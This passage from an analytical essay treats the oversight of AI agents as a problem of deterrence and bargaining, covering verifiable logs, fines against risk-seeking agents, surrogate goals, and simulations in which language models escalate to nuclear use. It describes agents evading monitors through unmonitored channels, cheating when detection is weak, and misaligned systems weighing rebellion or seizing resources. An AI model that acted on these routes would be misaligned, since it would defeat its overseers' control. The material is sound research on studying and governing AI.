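However, such a proof covers only the number the agent has committed to, which may not be the true one. To address this, Gopalakrishna combines the proof with an attestation that a particular program read the number from its source, but so far he has tested this only with a simulated attestation authority. The system also doesn't prove that a language model produced a given answer.

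One way to check which model an agent used is to run the declared model again on the same input and compare the outputs. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), this requires access to the same version of the model and exposes the agent's prompts. The paper proposes a zero-knowledge proof that the two outputs match. For an output of 4,000 characters, this proof needs about 73,000 arithmetic constraints, compared with about 10 billion to prove a language model's entire computation. The proof is smaller because it covers only the comparison, so the inspector still has to trust whoever ran the model the second time. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, consider full zero-knowledge audits of AI models most suitable for occasional checks on demand.

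Developers can keep a continuous record of what an agent does in a log where each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to AI agents, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. *Proof of Execution* (2026) combines this history with a record of what the agent had permission to do and what it did.

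These records cover only the actions that pass through the system. Gopalakrishna therefore recommends blocking any protected action that arrives without a valid proof, and warns that no proof can constrain an agent that can carry out the action another way. A trading agent with a second, unmonitored connection to the market could exceed its limit without leaving a trace in the log.

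## Deterring risk-seeking agents: certainty and severity of punishment

Logs and inspections discourage cheating only if an agent loses something when its partners catch it. The partners can raise the expected loss by catching more violations or by punishing each one more harshly. Harsher punishment usually takes fewer resources than catching more violations, but it works poorly on risk-seeking agents.

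### Becker's result

Becker (1974, first published 1968) argued in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of any other use of their time and resources. He compared two ways of raising the expected punishment by the same percentage: making conviction more likely and making the punishment harsher. Risk-seeking offenders respond more to the first, risk-averse offenders respond more to the second, and risk-neutral offenders respond equally to both.

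Suppose an agent has 10 units of resources and can cheat to raise that to 14. Its overseers can either catch 90% of cheating and impose a fine of 6, or catch 45% and impose a fine of 12. The expected fine is 5.4 in both cases, so cheating leaves the agent with 8.6 units on average. The table shows the certainty equivalent of cheating under each policy. The agent cheats if that value is more than 10.

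| Exponent k | Fine of 6, 90% caught | Fine of 12, 45% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 13.2 |

Both policies deter the agents with k = 1/2 and k = 1. The agent with k = 2 complies under the first policy and cheats under the second, because a 55% chance of keeping 14 units matters more to it than a 45% chance of ending up with 2. The agent with k = 10 cheats under both.

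Becker's proof compares slopes of the utility function. If Y is what the offender has after an unpunished offence, f is the fine and p is the chance of conviction, the offence has expected utility

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Raising p by 1% lowers this by 1% of p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. Raising f by 1% lowers it by about 1% of p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the slope of the utility function. The higher chance therefore has the larger effect if

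[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f).

The left side is the average slope between the punished and unpunished outcomes, and the right side is the slope at the punished outcome. A risk-seeking agent's utility function is convex, so it gets steeper as resources grow, and the agent loses less utility from losing another unit when it is poorer. The average slope is therefore always larger. For the agent with k = 2 facing a 90% chance of a fine of 6, the average slope is 22 and the slope at the punished outcome is 16.

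Becker also concluded that offenders who like risk would earn more on average in less risky legal work. Under the second policy, for example, the agent with k = 2 gives up a certain 10 units for an average of 8.6.

Overseers who don't know an agent's exponent should therefore prefer the more likely fine. A fine of 6 at 90% deters any agent with k up to about 6, while a fine of 12 at 45% deters only those with k up to about 1.7. Either fine should deter the nine models in the Rethink Priorities token game if they treat fines as they treat tokens, since the most risk-seeking model had an exponent of only about 1.1.

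Catching offenders is expensive. If offenders are risk-neutral, a government can halve the chance of conviction and double the punishment without changing the number of offences, while employing fewer police and judges. It could keep doing this until it caught very few offenders and punished them extremely severely. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. If offenders like risk, however, each trade of certainty for severity leads to more offences, and at some point the extra harm outweighs the saving.

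### The worst possible fine

There is also a limit to how far overseers can raise a fine. If they can take only the agent's resources, the worst they can do is leave it with nothing. The agent in the example then complies only if the chance of detection is above

1 − (10/14)^k.

The last column of the table gives this threshold, and the other two columns give the corresponding thresholds for smaller fines.

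| Exponent k | Detection needed with a fine of 6 | With a fine of 12 | With the loss of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 63% | 25% | 15% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 29% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

A harsher fine can replace a lot of monitoring for a risk-averse agent, but for an agent with k = 10, even taking everything it has hardly reduces the monitoring required. If a developer could check only 2% of its AI agents' actions, threatening total loss for any violation would, in this example, deter only agents with k below about 0.06.

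These thresholds depend on the running model, in which having nothing gives a utility of zero. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so an agent with that utility function would refuse any gamble that might leave it with exactly nothing. Overseers could also threaten something the agent values other than resources, but carrying out the threat might do great harm.

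### Agents with little to lose

The same limit arises in accident law. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that lawyers call judgment-proof because they may cause more harm than they can pay for. For instance, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

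Shavell proves that if injurers are liable for every accident they cause, those whose assets fall below a certain level will take no care. Above that level, injurers take more care the more they own. A negligence rule, under which only careless injurers have to pay, gives them a stronger incentive to take care.

For example, suppose a risk-neutral firm with $30,000 could cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. Precautions that take effort worth $2,000 would reduce the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the firm is liable for every accident, the precautions reduce its expected liability by 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so it doesn't take them. If it is liable only when careless, the precautions eliminate its expected liability of 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so it takes them. Overseers of AI agents could likewise penalise carelessness instead of bad outcomes, if they could observe how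 careful an agent had been.

The amount an agent keeps by complying matters as much as its exponent. In the next table, cheating again gains the agent 4 units, and the agent loses everything if its overseers catch it.

| Units the agent keeps by complying | Detection needed at k = 1/2 | At k = 1 | At k = 2 | At k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 32% |
| 10 | 15% | 29% | 49% | 96.5% |
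| 1 | 55% | 80% | 96% | 99.99999% |

An agent that keeps nothing by complying will cheat at any exponent unless detection is certain. For example, if an AI system cared only about resources it could use itself and expected its developers to delete it next week however well it behaved, the threat of deletion would give it no reason to comply today. Deterrence therefore requires the agent to have something it values that it will keep if it complies and lose if it doesn't.

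False alarms weaken deterrence by making compliance less valuable. Suppose overseers also wrongly punish 10% of agents that comply, taking everything they have. In the example with 10 units, the detection rate needed to deter cheating then rises from 15% to 24% for k = 1/2, and from 49% to 54% for k = 2. An overseer that catches more cheating by lowering its standard of proof may therefore not deter any more of it.

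One remedy is to exclude agents that have too little to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring participants in a potentially harmful activity to own a minimum level of assets. This requirement can improve participants' decisions, but it may also exclude people with few assets whose participation would have been worthwhile. An AI agent could meet such a requirement by posting a deposit. If its developer paid the deposit, though, the agent would have a reason to protect the deposit only if it cared about the developer's money.

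### Do criminals like risk?

Cesare Beccaria argued in his 1764 treatise *On Crimes and Punishments* that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, long before Becker offered an explanation. Becker cited two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the number of offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. He inferred that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

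Mungan and Klick (2016) question this inference in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, where they review several reasons why even risk-averse offenders might respond more to certainty than to severity. One reason, which they showed in their earlier paper *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, is that the authorities may confiscate an offender's gains. A higher chance of conviction then increases both the expected fine and the expected loss of the gains, while a larger fine increases only the expected fine.

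Suppose an agent with k = 1/2 has 10 units and can cheat to get 14. Its overseers catch half of all cheating, take back the 4 units and impose a fine of 2. Cheating is worth 10.8 units to the agent, so it cheats. If the overseers raise the fine by 50%, to 3, cheating is still worth 10.2 units. If they instead raise the detection rate by 50%, to 75%, cheating is worth only 9.3 units, and the agent complies. Someone who overlooked the confiscation might conclude from this response that the agent likes risk.

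This is consistent with Becker's theorem, which would count the 4 confiscated units as part of the punishment. Counted that way, the 50% rise in the fine raised the total punishment by only 17%, from 6 to 7. The dispute is about what studies of crime have measured. According to a reference article on FindLaw, Brown and Reynolds pointed out in 1973 that the inference that offenders are risk-seeking also fails if the model measures gains and losses relative to the offender's present income.

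Stigma has a similar effect. William Neilson and Harold Winter argued in 1997 that a conviction may bring a fixed harm, such as losing friends. A higher chance of conviction makes this harm more likely, but a longer sentence doesn't increase it. Mungan and Klick add that offenders may already be unable to pay their fines, in which case a larger fine has no effect.

People also tend to care less about the distant future, so the later years of a prison sentence deter them less. If someone discounts the future at 10% a year, a 20-year sentence is only 39% worse than a 10-year one, so doubling the sentence deters them less than doubling the chance of serving it. Michael Block and Robert Lind made this argument in 1975 and concluded that offenders could be risk-averse about money and risk-seeking about years in prison. Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*,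 found that discounting the future benefits of crime can also make risk-averse offenders more responsive to certainty than to severity, even if they mind each year in prison equally.

The evidence that certainty matters more than severity is uneven. In a frequently cited 1991 study, Jeffrey Grogger used the arrest records of Californians with criminal histories. He estimated each person's chance of punishment from the share of their past arrests that led to conviction, and the expected severity from their average past sentence. The chance of punishment had a statistically significant effect on how often they were arrested in 1986, but severity did not.

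Mungan and Klick doubt that Grogger's study shows much. People may not judge their chances of punishment from their own records alone, and neither measure varied at random, so other differences between the offenders could explain the result. A statistically significant effect also isn't necessarily larger than an insignificant one. Finally, Grogger compared a change in probability with a change in months of prison, without converting them to percentage changes.

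They consider a 1995 experiment by Block and Gerety more convincing. Students at the University of Arizona and inmates of an Arizona state prison bid for contracts, playing for real money, and could earn more by illegally fixing their bids. The researchers varied the likelihood and size of the penalty. The students responded more to its size and the prisoners more to its likelihood. The prisoners even seemed to collude more when the penalty was larger. Yet both groups appeared risk-averse when they answered hypothetical questions.

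The experiment supports Becker's view of offenders better than the arrest records do, although fixing bids is probably unlike the crimes most of the prisoners were serving time for. The prisoners' answers also differed from their behaviour, which is a reason to be cautious about tests of AI systems that use imaginary stakes. An AI system that responded more to monitoring than to penalties would not necessarily be risk-seeking. It might expect its overseers to take back its gains, or it might already stand to lose everything.

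### Threats that leave something to chance

If two armed agents can punish each other only by also destroying themselves, a threat to do so deliberately is hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described an alternative, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". One side does something that might lead to disaster for both, such as moving its forces close to the other's, and stops only if the other side yields. This threat is easier to believe because the side making it never has to choose the disaster.

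Suppose A and B are in a dispute in which the side that yields gets 30% of the stock and the other gets 70%. A disaster would leave both with nothing. If A creates a chance q of disaster and will give way if it doesn't happen, B can either yield and keep 30% or refuse and have a 1 − q chance of getting 70%. B yields if q is above its risk limit, which is

1 − (0.3/0.7)^k.

An agent yields when the chance of disaster exceeds 35% for k = 1/2, 57% for k = 1 and 82% for k = 2. If A has k = 2 and B has k = 1/2, A can make B yield by creating a 40% chance of disaster, while B would need to create a chance above 82% to make A yield.

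A also needs less confidence that its threat will work. If B refuses to yield, A will have taken a 40% risk and gained nothing, but A values the larger share so much more than the smaller one that it is willing to make the threat if it thinks B is at least 8% likely to yield. B would have to be at least 62% confident that A would yield before threatening A with an 85% chance of disaster. Raising the shared risk therefore puts more pressure on the more risk-averse side.

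Two agents with k = 2 are in more danger, since neither will yield until disaster is much more likely than not. The threat also fails, whatever the exponent, if yielding leaves an agent with nothing, because its risk limit is then 100%. Even near-certain disaster did not deter the AI in the townhouse story.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to such threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

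On each turn, each model predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation also included a form of Schelling's threat. Any action at the nuclear level, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three further steps. The other side couldn't tell that the escalation was accidental.

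These threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that involved at least a tactical nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action taken was returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

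Earlier simulations had also found that language models tend to escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Payne cites, reports this tendency in several models in simplified conflicts. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

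Payne's games don't show that the models are risk-seeking, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that backed down usually lost territory. The rules counted an all-out nuclear attack as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A model that escalated therefore ran much less risk of a shared disaster than a real leader would.

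The instructions also discouraged concessions. According to one scenario, backing down would make allies defect, and according to another, whichever side struck first would probably survive. Payne also made one leader cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk, and the other unpredictable, with a high tolerance. He argues that these personalities don't explain the results, since each model behaved distinctively whichever side it played.

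Gemini described its unpredictability as an advantage in 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Schelling had also discussed this strategy, in which an agent that seems willing to run any risk may get its way without having to run it. But Gemini won only 4 of its 12 games against the other models, while Claude won 8 and GPT-5.2 won 6. Claude was more selective. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but usually went further than announced at higher levels.

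Being believed didn't make the models safer either. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other's threats credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. In the games without a deadline, opponents believed GPT-5.2 would show restraint, so they escalated against it. According to Payne, the few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would carry out threats. The scoring may have contributed to this, because it gave a threat of strategic nuclear attack its full weight only after one side had used a nuclear weapon.

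GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its median peak of escalation lay between a threat to destroy major cities and a final nuclear warning. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

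Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a strong but limited preference for restraint, which deadline pressure could overcome. Alternatively, the model may have had less to lose, which can make even a risk-averse agent gamble. In the scenarios with deadlines, defeat could mean losing an entire mining concession, the destruction of the government or total annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in.

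These results are also statistically uncertain because they come from only 21 games. A better test would give models the same deadline but vary what the losing side keeps. If GPT-5.2 held back when defeat left it with 30% of the territory but escalated when defeat left it with nothing, this would suggest that the stakes mattered more than the time pressure.

In one game about the survival of a government, Gemini predicted that its "95% nuclear superiority" would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. With one turn left before the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Both models had already been told that defeat would end their government and their nation's independence, so Gemini's larger arsenal could add little to what GPT-5.2 stood to lose.

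## Limiting the harm when threats are carried out

Some threats fail, and an agent that has committed to a threat will then carry it out. In the earlier example where two agents could each commit to taking 90% of the stock, agents with k = 2 clashed 97% of the time. If clashes are this likely, what they destroy matters a great deal.

One proposal is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal that leads others to threaten something harmless instead of something valued by the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

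Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

1. Bob picks a harmless event that would cost Alice as much as the advertisements, such as burning $100 of her own money.
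2. He makes his agent care about preventing this exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements, and lets Alice know.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn $100, with the same chance of getting her way.
4. If the agent refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose Alice threatens to run advertisements that would cost Bob $1,000 unless he leaves the market. Leaving would cost him $600 and gain her $500. Bob's agent gives in 60% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat if it refuses.

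| Alice's threat | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | $760 | $260 |
| Burn $100 | $360 | $260 |

A surrogate goal removes the harm from threats that fail, but it doesn't protect Bob from extortion. He still loses the market as often as before.

### Making the harmless threat match the harmful one

Alice has no reason to prefer burning money if both threats work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper instead. If Bob's agent responded to a threat to burn $95 as it does to a threat to buy $100 of advertisements, Alice's average gain would rise to $262.

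Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If she suspects a trick, she will threaten the advertisements, which leaves Bob no worse off than before. But an agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because the agent wants to avoid threats against that goal too. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, or building the goal in from the start. He also suggests that a threatener might check the goal by simulating the agent. For example, Alice could run tests on a copy and compare how often it gives in to each threat.

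Surrogate goals might also lead to more threats. In Baumann's example, an agent comes to care about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so that someone who would have threatened to kill it threatens to make the sphere instead. Making the sphere is legal, unlike killing, so more people might be willing to make the new threat. If the sphere were too hard to make, threateners would lose leverage and might punish the agent for adopting the goal. Baumann proposes choosing a surrogate that is as attractive to threaten as the original goal.

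This is difficult when threateners differ in ways the agent can't see. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to its reputation. Suppose the advertisements would cost some of Bob's rivals $100, and others $1,000 because their customers would object. At the odds above, only the $100 rivals would threaten him. If his agent responds to threats to burn $100, the $1,000 rivals will start making threats too. If it responds only to threats to burn $1,000, the $100 rivals will go back to threatening advertisements.

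The surrogate goal should also rarely matter outside threats, which is why Baumann's sphere has such a precise diameter. It should also be unrelated to the original goal. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both goals at once. A threatener might still combine two unrelated threats to increase the pressure, so Baumann suggests making the agent's dislike of the sphere grow with its size, which would let the threatener threaten a bigger sphere instead.

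Surrogate goals are harder to coordinate among several agents. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, no single harmless threat would pressure them all, so a threatener may prefer to threaten Alice's life.

The agent might also want to change its goals again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that an agent that truly cared about the sphere would have reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, and so on. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, though he isn't sure how best to implement this.

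Surrogate goals help only if the threatened harm is meant to put pressure on someone. In the townhouse story, the bomb also stops the AI from taking the house. If the human had threatened to make a platinum sphere that the AI hated just as much, a failed attack would have spared the universe, but the AI could then have attacked again.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play a game that leaves no party worse off, whatever would otherwise have happened. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the concept with an example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert. Both commissions will raise an army, because a country without one is open to invasion. If both demand the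 desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions pursue without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
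| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The outcomes for both countries are then the same as with armies, except that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, since otherwise the other country could raise an army and invade.

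The commissions have to keep treating a clash as a disaster. If they pursued the real payoffs, demanding would always be better than refraining, so both would demand and each country would get 1. That would be worse for Aliceland if Bobbesia would otherwise have backed down and let it have 2.

Neither country would lose by the change, however likely the commissions were to demand the desert, so nobody needs to estimate how likely a war was. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If each commission would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

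Some promises may be easier to verify than others. Others can easily see whether a commission has raised an army, but they would struggle to see how it really values a clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify after the fact.

### Does the guarantee depend on risk attitudes?

Bob doesn't need to know Alice's attitude to risk if the surrogate threat gives her the same outcomes with the same probabilities as the original. Whichever threat she makes, she has a 60% chance of getting the market and a 40% chance of losing $100, so she values the two threats equally at any exponent. A surrogate threat that differs in its cost and its chance of success is less reliable.

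Suppose a threatener has 10 units of resources and will have 14 if its target gives in. The original threat works 60% of the time, and carrying it out uses up 6 units. The surrogate threat works 50% of the time, and carrying it out uses up 3. The table shows the threatener's certainty equivalents.

| Exponent k | No threat | Original threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 9.27 | 10.20 |
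| 1 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.14 | 11.07 |

The surrogate goal leads the cautious threatener (k = 1/2) to make the surrogate threat, when before it would have made none. The goal does not change the behavior of the risk-seeking threatener, which keeps making the original threat.

The payoffs in the tables for safe Pareto improvements are utilities, so they already include each side's attitude to risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat two games as having the same structure if multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant turns one game into the other. These changes do not affect the player's choices, as is true of any von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. In practice, though, someone has to decide which real outcomes are better than war, and that can depend on the exponent.

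Two agents with k = 2, for instance, may prefer an evenly matched war to an even split. But if the war would damage the prize, a lottery with the same odds is better than the war at any exponent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses such a lottery as an example. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes a similar arrangement, in which agents that fail to agree simulate a war and honour the result.

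Payments between the agents make their risk attitudes matter more. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a game in which two players each dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, in which case player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 would never choose this on its own, because swerving always gives it more.

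The players could agree to choose between two tokens, labelled "dare" and "swerve", which determine their real actions and payments. For example, if only player 1 picks "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The agreement halves every payoff in the original game and adds 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. The players should therefore pick tokens as they would have picked actions. In experiments on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and more valuable.

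This works if the payoffs are utilities, but not necessarily if they are dollars. For an agent with k = 2 and no other money, $3 is a third of the way from $1 to $5 in utility, while $4 is 44% of the way from $3 to $5. The middle outcome has become relatively more attractive, so the agent might swerve more often than before. The agreement would have to pay about $3.79 instead of $4 to preserve the original proportions, and its designers could calculate that amount only if they knew the exponent.

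### Programs that renegotiate

Even if a new game is better than the original no matter how the commissions play, a country might prefer some other plan, such as ordering its commission to always demand the desert. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore start from whatever strategies the agents would have chosen. Their agents also estimate what others will do and maximise expected utility. Each submits a program that can read the others' code, as in program equilibrium.

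In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. This can happen if each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its original strategy. In the example, both assistants still insist on their favourite slots, but they switch to slot 3 if those slots don't match.

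DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent is willing to use some program of this kind if it is certain that others won't punish it. If the other agent doesn't renegotiate, nothing changes, and if they agree on an improvement, both gain. But the agents still have to choose among improvements. One assistant might propose slot 1 as the replacement while the other proposes slot 2, which recreates the original dispute.

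To reduce this problem, each program can announce which outcomes it would accept, depending on the other's program, and a fixed rule then picks one that both accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, each agent will be willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both at least their lowest payoff from any outcome that wastes nothing. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each agent. An agent can safely offer this much because its opponent gains no more than it would have if the agent had given in.

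The guarantee can be weak. If two agents are dividing a stock that either could win outright, the lowest payoff an agent can get when nothing is wasted is zero, so the guarantee allows them to destroy the whole stock. It still rules out a war that also destroys what they already owned. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda adds that the published algorithm needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so gives opponents little reason not to bargain harder.

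### Why safer conflict can lead to higher demands

Making conflict less harmful can also make agents more willing to risk it. Suppose again that two agents can each commit to demanding 90% of the stock or be ready to yield, but a clash now leaves each with 11% instead of nothing. An agent that yields to a committed one gets only 10%, so an agent that responds to the new payoffs will always commit. The table shows each agent's certainty equivalent.

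| Exponent k | Clash leaves nothing | Clash leaves 11%, agents behave as before | Clash leaves 11%, agents always commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 29% | 36% | 11% |
| 1 | 18% | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 11% |

Making conflict less harmful helps both agents if their demands stay the same, but hurts both if they demand more as a result. An agent that truly cares about its surrogate goal has no reason to demand more, because a failed negotiation is still just as bad for it. But its principal knows that the surrogate threat is harmless, and might instruct the agent to bargain more aggressively.

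According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, other agents will join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, but it is unclear how they would check this. They might require an agent to demand the same share whether or not they join. An agent could pass this test by always demanding 60%, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the others wouldn't join. A stricter test would also rule out this strategy.

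The order of decisions may therefore matter. If an AI system adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, it has something at stake in that decision. If its developers fix its demands beforehand, they may set them too high. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The agenda gives the example of an AI system that needs human approval to change its values. If a war had killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

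### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with a harmful threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens either to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner or to burn its own money unless he buys a listing in its directory. The model had to decide whether he should give in.

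The researchers compared four methods:

- Prompting: they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to the harmful threats.
- Three steps: one prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, another asked it to rewrite any such threat as the harmful one, and a third asked it to respond to the rewritten scenario.
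- Three steps with training: they also fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

Each of the three steps used a separate conversation, so when the model made its decision, it didn't know that the real threat was harmless. If it had known, it might have been less willing to give in.

The researchers tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the harmful one. They measured the gap as the average squared difference between these two rates, so a value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

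Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was almost as good, and prompting did much worse. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is less reliable because the model often refused to rewrite the threat, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had valid answers.

The researchers also checked whether the methods had changed how the models responded to burning money in general, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody threatened to burn it. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Prompting changed it by a little over 5% when the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10% when it couldn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%.

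Prompting had other side effects. It changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and it made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some capability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but the model refused far more questions about its attitudes. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the capability tests.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones might follow the simple prompt better, although the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. The researchers had to adjust their instructions before the experiment could work, because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas.

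The experiments tested only the agent receiving the threat. The scenarios specified what the threatener would do, so the results don't show whether a real threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real or choose to threaten it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. Such a test could also vary the threatener's attitude to risk, to see whether risk-seeking agents are harder to deflect toward the surrogate goal.

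## Training AI systems to be risk-averse so that they can be paid to cooperate

Developers could train an AI system to be risk-averse, so that it would rather accept a modest payment than risk a fight. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, June 2026) in case the system turns out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned system that gains nothing by cooperating has little to lose by rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill would therefore pay the system for its work and, after some vetting, let it spend the money on its own goals.

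### How large the offer must be

Suppose an AI system thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing everything if it rebels, and will get nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral, its developers have to offer it more than half of all resources for its cooperation. A system that received so much could soon be in a position to take the rest. It might also doubt that anyone would honour such a promise, in which case its developers have to offer more. If it thinks they are only 51% likely to pay, they have to offer it 98% of everything.

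A CARA agent with α = 0.01 is much cheaper. Its utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of seizing everything has an expected utility of about 0.5, however much there is to seize. If it is 51% confident of receiving x dollars for cooperating, it prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

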